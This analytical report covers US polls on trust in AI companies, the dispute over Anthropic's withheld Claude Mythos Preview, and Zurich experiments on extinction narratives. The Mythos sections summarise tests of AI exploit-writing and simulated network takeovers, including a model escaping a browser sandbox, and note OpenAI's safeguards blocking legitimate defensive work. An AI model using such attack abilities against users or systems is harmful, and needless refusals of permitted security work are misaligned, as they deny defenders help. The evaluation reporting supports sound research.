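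Suspicion of the companies' motives does not seem to stop people from supporting the rules. In the same survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 81% supported letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. Anthropic has proposed both. The survey offered no neutral answer, so the percentages are probably too high, but not by enough to erase majorities this large.

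Verasight didn't say who had proposed these rules, and naming the proposer can affect support. It tested this effect on another proposal, which would make AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. When the question credited the idea to "a Senator", 69% supported it, and when it named Senator Bernie Sanders, 64% did. That gap is near the limit of what chance could explain. Among Republicans the drop was larger, from 59% to 48%. Verasight did not run the same test with an AI company's name, so its results don't show whether distrust of a company lowers support for its proposals.

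### Who people would trust to decide

People can think a company is selfish and still trust it to do its job, as many airline passengers probably do. So pollsters also ask about trust directly.

An AI company, Anthropic (2026), commissioned the largest of these surveys. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology develops and how people use it, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

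The result is easier to believe because it is unflattering and Anthropic paid for the poll. It is also partly convenient for Anthropic, though, which presents it alongside its own proposals for independent testing. The stated margin of error is 0.6 points, but the real error is probably larger because YouGov's panel is made up of volunteers. The total includes people who answered "don't know", so the other 85% don't necessarily distrust the companies.

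Other pollsters got higher figures by asking for less:

- Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a yearly series with Bentley University, reports that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. "Businesses" covers any firm that uses AI, most of which don't build it.
- Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) puts confidence in tech leaders at 33% in November 2026, lower than for the other groups Pew asked about.
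- For a report in June, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults. According to Diario TI's *Dario Amodei admite que la industria de la IA aún no cumple*, a Spanish-language article, about six in ten had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. That leaves up to four in ten who had some confidence or weren't sure.

Letting a company make the decisions takes more trust than expecting it to behave reasonably, so the 15%, 27% and 33% figures can all be accurate. In a separate survey, Verasight asked who should be "primarily responsible" for the safety of AI, and 43% chose the companies developing it, ahead of the government (28%) and an independent body (26%). People may have meant that whoever makes a dangerous thing should answer for it, which would be consistent with Anthropic's 15%. In Anthropic's survey, the most popular way to make AI serve humanity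 was to hold companies legally liable for harm, which 47% put in their top three.

Of these pollsters, only Gallup asks the same question every year, so its results can show a trend. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose in 2024 and 2025, then fell from 31% to 27% in 2026, which is still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. A four-point drop in one year is weak evidence of a decline. The change among people aged 18 to 29 is stronger evidence, though such subgroups are small. Their trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

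### Distrust of AI, or of big companies

These low figures might have little to do with AI if people feel the same about every large company. Verasight's June survey is the best check for that, because the same people rated AI companies and seven other industries on whether they do more good or more harm.

| Type of company | More good than harm | About equal | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
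| Banks and financial institutions | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Pharmaceutical companies | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| AI companies | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| Oil and gas companies | 25% | 34% | 40% |
| Social media companies | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| Prediction markets | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Casinos | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Tobacco companies | 7% | 19% | 75% |

People rate AI companies about the same as oil and gas companies, well above social media companies and below banks. Personal experience probably explains little of this, since 63% said AI companies had made no difference to their finances.

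Many Americans also distrust the government on AI. In the CBS poll, 67% doubted that US government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, and Diario TI reports that 67% in Pew's survey had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In Anthropic's survey, AI companies and the federal government were only five points apart. Much of the distrust of AI companies therefore looks like Americans' general distrust of powerful institutions.

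Trust in AI companies also depends on the alternative, so someone can distrust a company and still want it to be able to refuse the military. When Verasight asked who was better placed to judge whether a model was safe, 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they didn't know enough about the dispute. But in a March poll by YouGov (2026), many Americans thought AI companies should be able to limit how the military used their tools.

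Some of the distrust concerns AI itself. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys with different wording and finds more negative than positive views in every one. Wording still affected the results. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Fortune (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. Disliking the technology and disliking its makers probably reinforce each other, and a poll taken at one time can't show which came first.

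All of these surveys covered Americans, and people elsewhere may see the companies differently. YouGov notes that in Britain a theme similar to creativity, art and intellectual property drew the strongest engagement and the most negative feeling, while it was the least mentioned theme in the American interviews. That suggests a grievance about what the companies take from artists and writers, but it doesn't measure trust. In a seven-country study, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. This fits Verasight's American result, in which people who doubted the companies' motives and people who didn't could both favour strict rules.

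### Amodei's "crisis of trust"

On 15 August 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his explanation for the public's mood in a long post on X. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports that he was replying to Gavin Baker, an investor who had said Amodei's warnings were fuelling a backlash, particularly against data centres. Baker wanted him to be a more positive advocate for his industry.

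Amodei replied that he had talked about risks and benefits in roughly equal measure. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, he called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that "go back decades". Ordinary people, he wrote, suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought a "glitzy marketing campaign" wouldn't help, because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, adds that Amodei intends to be honest about the risks in the meantime. He believes this won't lose more trust than avoiding the subject would, and may gain some.

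The polls mostly support him on how widespread the distrust is, but they fit less well with the idea that AI is just the latest target of an old suspicion. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Distrust that built up over decades can't explain a fall and a rise within three years. The executives' warnings can't easily explain it either, because they continued while opinion was improving.

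A weaker form of Baker's charge is still plausible. The most common fear in Anthropic's survey was job loss, at 64%. Amodei had said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, a warning that Ma says he has since toned down. Fewer people worried about AI "going rogue" than about crime, surveillance or terrorism. If Amodei's warnings frightened the public, the one about jobs is the most likely to have done so. But people can also work out for themselves that a machine that does office work might take office jobs, and a poll can't show where a fear came from.

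Amodei may be too pessimistic about how people see the promise to cure cancer. In the CBS poll, 71% agreed that companies are promoting AI to make scientific and medical advances. Curing diseases was the most popular hope in Anthropic's survey, where 48% put it in their top three. But people can think a company is trying to cure cancer without expecting it to succeed.

His remedy has a precedent in the drug industry, which already cures diseases. In Verasight's ratings, 35% thought that pharmaceutical companies do more good than harm and 31% thought the reverse. That is a better rating than AI companies received, but opinion is still closely divided. A separate Verasight survey found that the drug industry was the only one that more people wanted significantly regulated than AI. Real cures might earn AI companies some goodwill, but people might still want them regulated.

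Amodei had argued in his defence that people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a check on corporate power. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wasn't persuaded and replied that regulation often comes about because rich industry groups get the government to write rules that suit them. Verasight's respondents partly agreed with both men. Their most common view of the companies' proposals was close to Sacks's suspicion, but large majorities still wanted rules.

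Amodei's explanation also suits him. It doesn't blame his warnings, and The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* reports that he wrote as Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that backers expected to value it at $2 trillion. But he told potential investors that the best criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they haven't yet delivered on their big promises, which could make the shares harder to sell.

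None of these polls tests his claim that a company loses no trust by being candid. Testing it would take a survey experiment in which some people hear a company admit a danger and others hear it mention only the benefits.

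## Claude Mythos Preview and the accusation of fear-based marketing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it thought could hack better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. This was the kind of candid warning that Dario Amodei defended four months later, when he wrote about a crisis of trust. Some programmers found Anthropic's approach sensible, but Sam Altman, the chief executive of its rival OpenAI, called it marketing.

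### A model the public could not buy

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected even though automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times. Maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement.

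An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, a working method for turning the flaw into a break-in. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of its tests, gives Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons for the model's limited release. In one test, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the test.

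Anthropic expected other companies to build models this capable soon, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page technical description, the first it had issued for a model it wasn't selling to the public.

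The announcement got attention far outside the software industry. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* cites reports that Trump administration officials urged Wall Street banks to test the model and that British financial regulators were hurrying to assess the risk. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was probably warranted this time. He had looked up the OpenBSD fix in the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

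### The charges, and the precedent of GPT-2

Altman made his charge of "fear-based marketing" later in April. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, took a similar line in a memo to staff that Platformer quotes, saying Anthropic had built its story on "fear, restriction, and the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, publicly rejected that description and asked OpenAI's leaders to stop caricaturing Anthropic.

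David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had made a related charge in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. He described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

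Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company and that Amodei rebutted the charge himself.

Neither accuser was neutral. Altman competes with Anthropic, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Altman has also been making alarming statements about AI for years. Platformer reports that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that in 2023 he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. The column discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. This doesn't settle whether Altman and Sacks were right,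 but it is a reason to check their claims as carefully as Anthropic's.

OpenAI had already announced a model while holding it back. In February 2019 it described GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing in convincing prose, but released only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. Many researchers accused it of hype. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built and published their own copy. Amodei, Clark and Brundage all worked at OpenAI at the time and were among those who signed the announcement.

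GPT-2 supports the sceptics in one respect, because the danger OpenAI described did not arrive as soon as its caution implied. It is a weaker example of selling through fear, because OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product to sell at the time, although the attention may have helped it raise money and recruit. The GPT-2 warning also depended on a guess about how people would behave, whereas much of the Mythos warning concerned flaws in particular programs, which other people could look up and fix.

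The accusation against Anthropic combines three claims that need different evidence, and any one of them could be true without the others. The first is that the company exaggerated the danger. The second is that the exaggeration helps it sell. The third is that the resulting restrictions, whether a company or a government imposes them, keep powerful AI in a few hands.

### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

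The best early check came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder kind was a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

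The institute's simulated network had no defenders or security tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had got in, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in May a newer version finished both.

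In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the charge in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 hacking tests, mostly of the ability to write exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the model was ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, which Epoch found understandable because some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview and others had relied on tests that were too easy to distinguish the models.

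There is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given away up to $100 million of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

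Anthropic's own figures also drop somewhat when checked. In a May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that the model had flagged 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. At that rate, just under 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed as serious, which is still a large number in software that much of the internet runs on.

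So the ability that Anthropic gave as a main reason for holding the model back is also the best supported. Anthropic's warning that the fallout from such models "could be severe" is a forecast, which is much harder to check. GPT-5.5's launch brought no hacking catastrophe, and the sceptics count this in their favour. Anthropic's supporters can point out that the company had predicted that a rival would soon have similar abilities. Neither side can say what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards.

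### Does the warning help to sell the product?

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview warned about the model's hacking ability, then gave test scores higher than any other model's and, further down the page, a price. A bank's security team wants to buy the same skill that makes the model dangerous, so even an accurate warning advertises the model. Similarly, a locksmith who shows a homeowner that her front door opens in ten seconds with a strip of plastic is telling the truth, and will probably sell her a lock. The commercial benefit to Anthropic is therefore no evidence that the warning was false.

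Anthropic's defenders also argue that a firm merely trying to sell would have released its best model. The strength of that argument depends on how much money Anthropic gave up by waiting, which it has not published. Platformer put the company's revenue at the time at $30 billion a year, which Dresser thought was about $8 billion too high. At $30 billion a year, the $100 million of free use is little more than one day's revenue, and it went to some of the largest potential customers in the world, much like a free trial. The lost sales probably mattered more. If a general release had raised revenue by just 5%, nine weeks without it would have cost about $260 million, though some of those sales would have come later.

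The public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards against hacking and some biological questions. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. To a suspicious reader, this looks like a marketing campaign that ran its course. It is also roughly what Anthropic had announced, since it had said from the start that it wanted to sell such models once it had better safeguards, and in May that this would be "in the near future". Both explanations would lead to the same sequence of events, so independent tests of how well the June safeguards held would distinguish between them better than the dates can.

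A shortage of computing power may also have been a motive. Dresser's memo accused Anthropic of failing to buy enough, though OpenAI had an interest in making that accusation. A shortage would not make the model less dangerous, but it would mean that Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to by restricting the model, because it could not have run it for all its customers anyway.

### Who gets the strongest models?

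OpenAI was preparing a restricted release before Altman made his accusation. Two days after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a product with advanced hacking skills for a small set of partners. On 30 April Altman confirmed that OpenAI would offer GPT-5.5 Cyber to "critical cyber defenders". AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, pointed out the contradiction in its headline.

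| Date in 2026 | Company and model | What the public could use | What selected users could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Nothing | The full model, for 11 partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 30 April | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Cyber | Not this version | The version for "critical cyber defenders" |
| 9 June | Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with safeguards | Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted |
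| 1 September (announced) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Astra, with limits on hacking | Advanced hacking features, for a small group of testers |

Astra is the most telling case because OpenAI was judging its own product. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level its internal safety rules reserve for the most dangerous hacking ability. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more often, and it turned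 down 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These limits have drawbacks for OpenAI too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to protect themselves. The safeguards could also interrupt customers whose work had nothing to do with security. In a separate account of how it secured its research systems, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

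Altman could still say that Anthropic exaggerated in April and that Astra, a later and stronger model, really is dangerous. But OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5 Cyber in the same month that he accused Anthropic, which makes that position harder to defend. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to show that Anthropic's caution was unnecessary, so its decision to impose similar limits is evidence that the danger is real. It is much weaker evidence about anyone's motives, since a cynic could reply that OpenAI copied Anthropic for the publicity.

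The claim that AI is being kept in few hands is partly true, whatever the motives. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, and in April they got a tool that their smaller competitors couldn't buy. The best argument for this arrangement is that there were too few people to fix flaws. Anthropic reported in May that the maintainers of open-source software had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws disclosed to them, and that some had asked it to slow down. If more people had been searching for flaws, the backlog would have grown, and some of the searchers would have been criminals. That argument supports a delay, but it weakens as the repairs catch up. On 6 October Anthropic opened access further by expanding a scheme through which security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions, although it still decides who qualifies.

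The Mythos episode offers little support for Sacks's charge that Anthropic uses fear to win friendly laws. By June, Anthropic was fighting US export controls that barred it from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI went ahead with an update to GPT-5.5 Cyber that scored slightly higher on one hacking test. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why the two companies fared differently, so the controls may have had little to do with Anthropic's warning.

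A rule's design is better evidence of regulatory capture than the tone of the company supporting it. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it mostly burdens companies like Anthropic rather than start-ups. Sacks could answer that dozens of differing state laws would still burden small firms. Companies can also seek favourable rules without frightening anyone. According to Platformer, OpenAI lobbied against an earlier California safety bill and backed one in Illinois that would shield it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.

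### How much a suspect warning is worth

A listener who suspects marketing doesn't have to ignore the warning. She has to ask how much more likely the company would be to issue it if the danger were real than if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

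The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, so her odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. She thinks the company would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and, because warnings are good for business, 0.6 if it were not. The company's warning therefore multiplies her odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which gives 0.375. To convert the odds back into a probability, she divides them by one plus the odds, and 0.375 ÷ 1.375 is about 27%.

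| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that profits from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Company that gives up sales in order to warn | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Independent tester | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |

Everyone in the table would warn of a real danger equally often, so the difference comes entirely from how often the listener expects a false alarm. The cost of withholding Mythos Preview therefore matters, because a company that has to give up sales to issue a warning has less reason to issue a false one. The GPT-2 warning has the opposite effect, because every warning that seems to come to nothing makes the next one look more like a habit.

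The same arithmetic applies to Altman. Suppose the listener, who now puts the probability that the danger is real at 27%, hears a rival call the warning marketing. She thinks the rival would do so with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.9 if it were not. Her odds fall by a third, from 0.375 to 0.25, which returns her to 20%, her estimate before she heard the company's warning.

The example assumes that the danger is either real or not, but the institute found that Mythos Preview was dangerous to weakly defended networks and did not settle whether it was dangerous to better-defended ones. The example also assumes that the listener knows how often each speaker would raise a false alarm, when in practice she has to guess, perhaps from past warnings. Finally, it assumes that the tester's verdict is independent. A tester that only repeated what the company had told it would add nothing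 to the company's warning. The institute ran its own tests, so its verdict does add something, although it could only test a model that Anthropic let it use.

A listener who follows the formula becomes less worried after a warning only if she thinks the company is more likely to warn when nothing is wrong than when something is. Otherwise, the warning leaves her at least as worried as before, however suspicious she is. Real listeners may not follow the formula, and some may dismiss the whole subject because they distrust the warning.

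## Do extinction headlines distract from present harms? The Zurich experiments

Even a sincere and accurate warning can do harm if it draws attention away from something more urgent. Critics have made this charge against talk of extinction since May 2023, when leading researchers and executives, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The critics argue that attention is limited and that machines ending humanity make a more gripping story than a biased hiring program, so the more people hear about extinction, the less they will care about discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis.

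Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, said in October 2023 that treating hypothetical harms as more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and also thought that such talk suited technology companies. But Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, similarly complained that speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems, so the distraction argument can evidently suit a technology company too.

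People who rejected the charge replied that worry about one danger of a technology could just as easily spread to its other dangers. Both sides mostly asserted their views until two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

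### Five headlines and three kinds of rating

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three of the groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity, another's covered current harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's covered AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

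The researchers ran the experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The participants were volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology but were not random samples of either country. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses for each study, putting their predictions on record before they had the data.

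In February, participants rated "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. That wording combines two ideas, since someone can think AI is capable of designing a plague and still think it never will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this, and in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The June study used all three ratings, which they call capability, likelihood and impact.

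### What the headlines changed

The table gives the reported effects of the extinction headlines. The last column shows roughly how often a gap that large would appear by chance if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi raised these figures to allow for the number of tests they ran. A figure below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
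|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
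| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Readers of extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Their ratings of immediate harms did not fall as the distraction hypothesis predicts. Six of the seven changes were increases, though only the one from February was significant.

The headlines also did not change the order of people's concerns. In the June study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Similarly, in Anthropic's much larger survey of late 2025, far more people feared job loss than AI "going rogue".

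### How firm the "no" is

The June study found no fall, which doesn't prove there was none, but it was large enough to limit how big any fall is likely to have been. On the ten-point scales, its figures imply 95% intervals of about −0.1 to 0.4 for the capability of AI to cause immediate harms, −0.2 to 0.3 for their likelihood and −0.2 to 0.4 for their impact. A fall of more than about a fifth of a point on any of these scales is therefore unlikely, at least among similar people who have just read five headlines.

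In May, readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This was the largest change on a ten-point scale in the table, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not reappear in June, when there were more participants. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so the design may explain part of the gap. Half of the May sample was British, and participants in May rated one statement about each type of outcome, while those in June rated all of them. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance. These figures make a large distraction effect very unlikely but leave a slight one possible, so the "do not distract" in the paper's title is a little too strong.

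The use of ratings matters more than the May result. Ratings don't force anyone to choose between dangers, because a person can give them all nine out of ten. Distraction is about what people neglect when they can't attend to everything. Someone might rate discrimination by AI just as highly after reading about extinction, and still write to her senator about extinction. In this report's terms, Hoes and Gilardi's main measures capture risk perception and not salience. The earlier studies did include rankings, a question on the importance of other social issues and a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the published test of the distraction hypothesis uses only the ratings.

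Rating a risk as more likely also isn't the same as worrying about it more. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply on the forum LessWrong by a writer who takes extinction seriously, objects that respondents only judged catastrophe to be less likely. Respondents rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. This is odd, because a catastrophe for all of humanity would presumably include job losses. Perhaps the scale didn't go high enough to show a difference, or respondents didn't picture the catastrophe very concretely.

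The same reply claims that extinction headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms. Only the February result supports this, and it came from the muddled question that the researchers later replaced.

### A whole article instead of five headlines

Headlines are short, and a 2025 experiment in *Science Communication* used something closer to what a newspaper reader gets. In May 2024, the researchers gave Americans a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then went straight to the questions, while others first read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. On education, the positive article promised personal tutoring, while the negative one predicted that pupils would stop learning to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

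Everyone answered on scales from 1 to 7. These are the average differences from the group that read only the definition:

| Question | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effects on daily life will be | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no clear change | +0.21 |
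| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | no clear change | +0.31 |

The gloomy article reduced support for AI development by about a tenth of the scale, and the cheerful one raised it by less than half as much. The effect on support for regulation was much smaller, which fits the climate experiments, where beliefs changed more than policy views.

The paper reports the same pair of figures for two different questions, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and whether to develop it further, so one pair may be a copying error. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This rule could not affect the control group, who had no article to read. The final control group had 1,330 people, but the two article groups had only 829 and 877. If the groups started out equal in size, the rule removed about a third of the readers,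 and the more patient ones who remained may have differed from the control group before reading anything. The comparison between the two article groups is safer because the same rule applied to both. They differed by 0.91 points in support for developing AI further.

The length of the text probably matters. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 experiment, gave people a single sentence instead of an article. Support for developing AI was 55% among those who read that it "could spell the end of humanity", along with other dangers, 58% among those who read no such sentence, and 59% among those who read a hopeful one. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

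None of this tests distraction directly, because nobody in the *Science Communication* experiment read an article about extinction alone. The experiment does show that reading about ordinary harms is enough to turn people against building AI, at least for a few minutes. It can't show which harms changed their views, because the gloomy article covered several. Campaigners, including Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, have drawn a similar conclusion about ordinary harms from their own message tests.

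### Newspapers, lawmakers and funders

Critics like Buolamwini worried less about what a reader thinks after five headlines than about which issues reach readers and lawmakers in the first place. Front pages, legislative hours and foundation money are limited, so a year of extinction stories could push discrimination out of the places where people decide what to do about it, even if no individual cared less about it. An experiment with individual readers can't test this, because the researchers choose what participants read.

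Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, distinguished between its two versions when the Zurich paper came out. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* reports that he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the version about advocacy groups and public policy had not held up either. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he wrote, campaigners on extinction and campaigners on present harms had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

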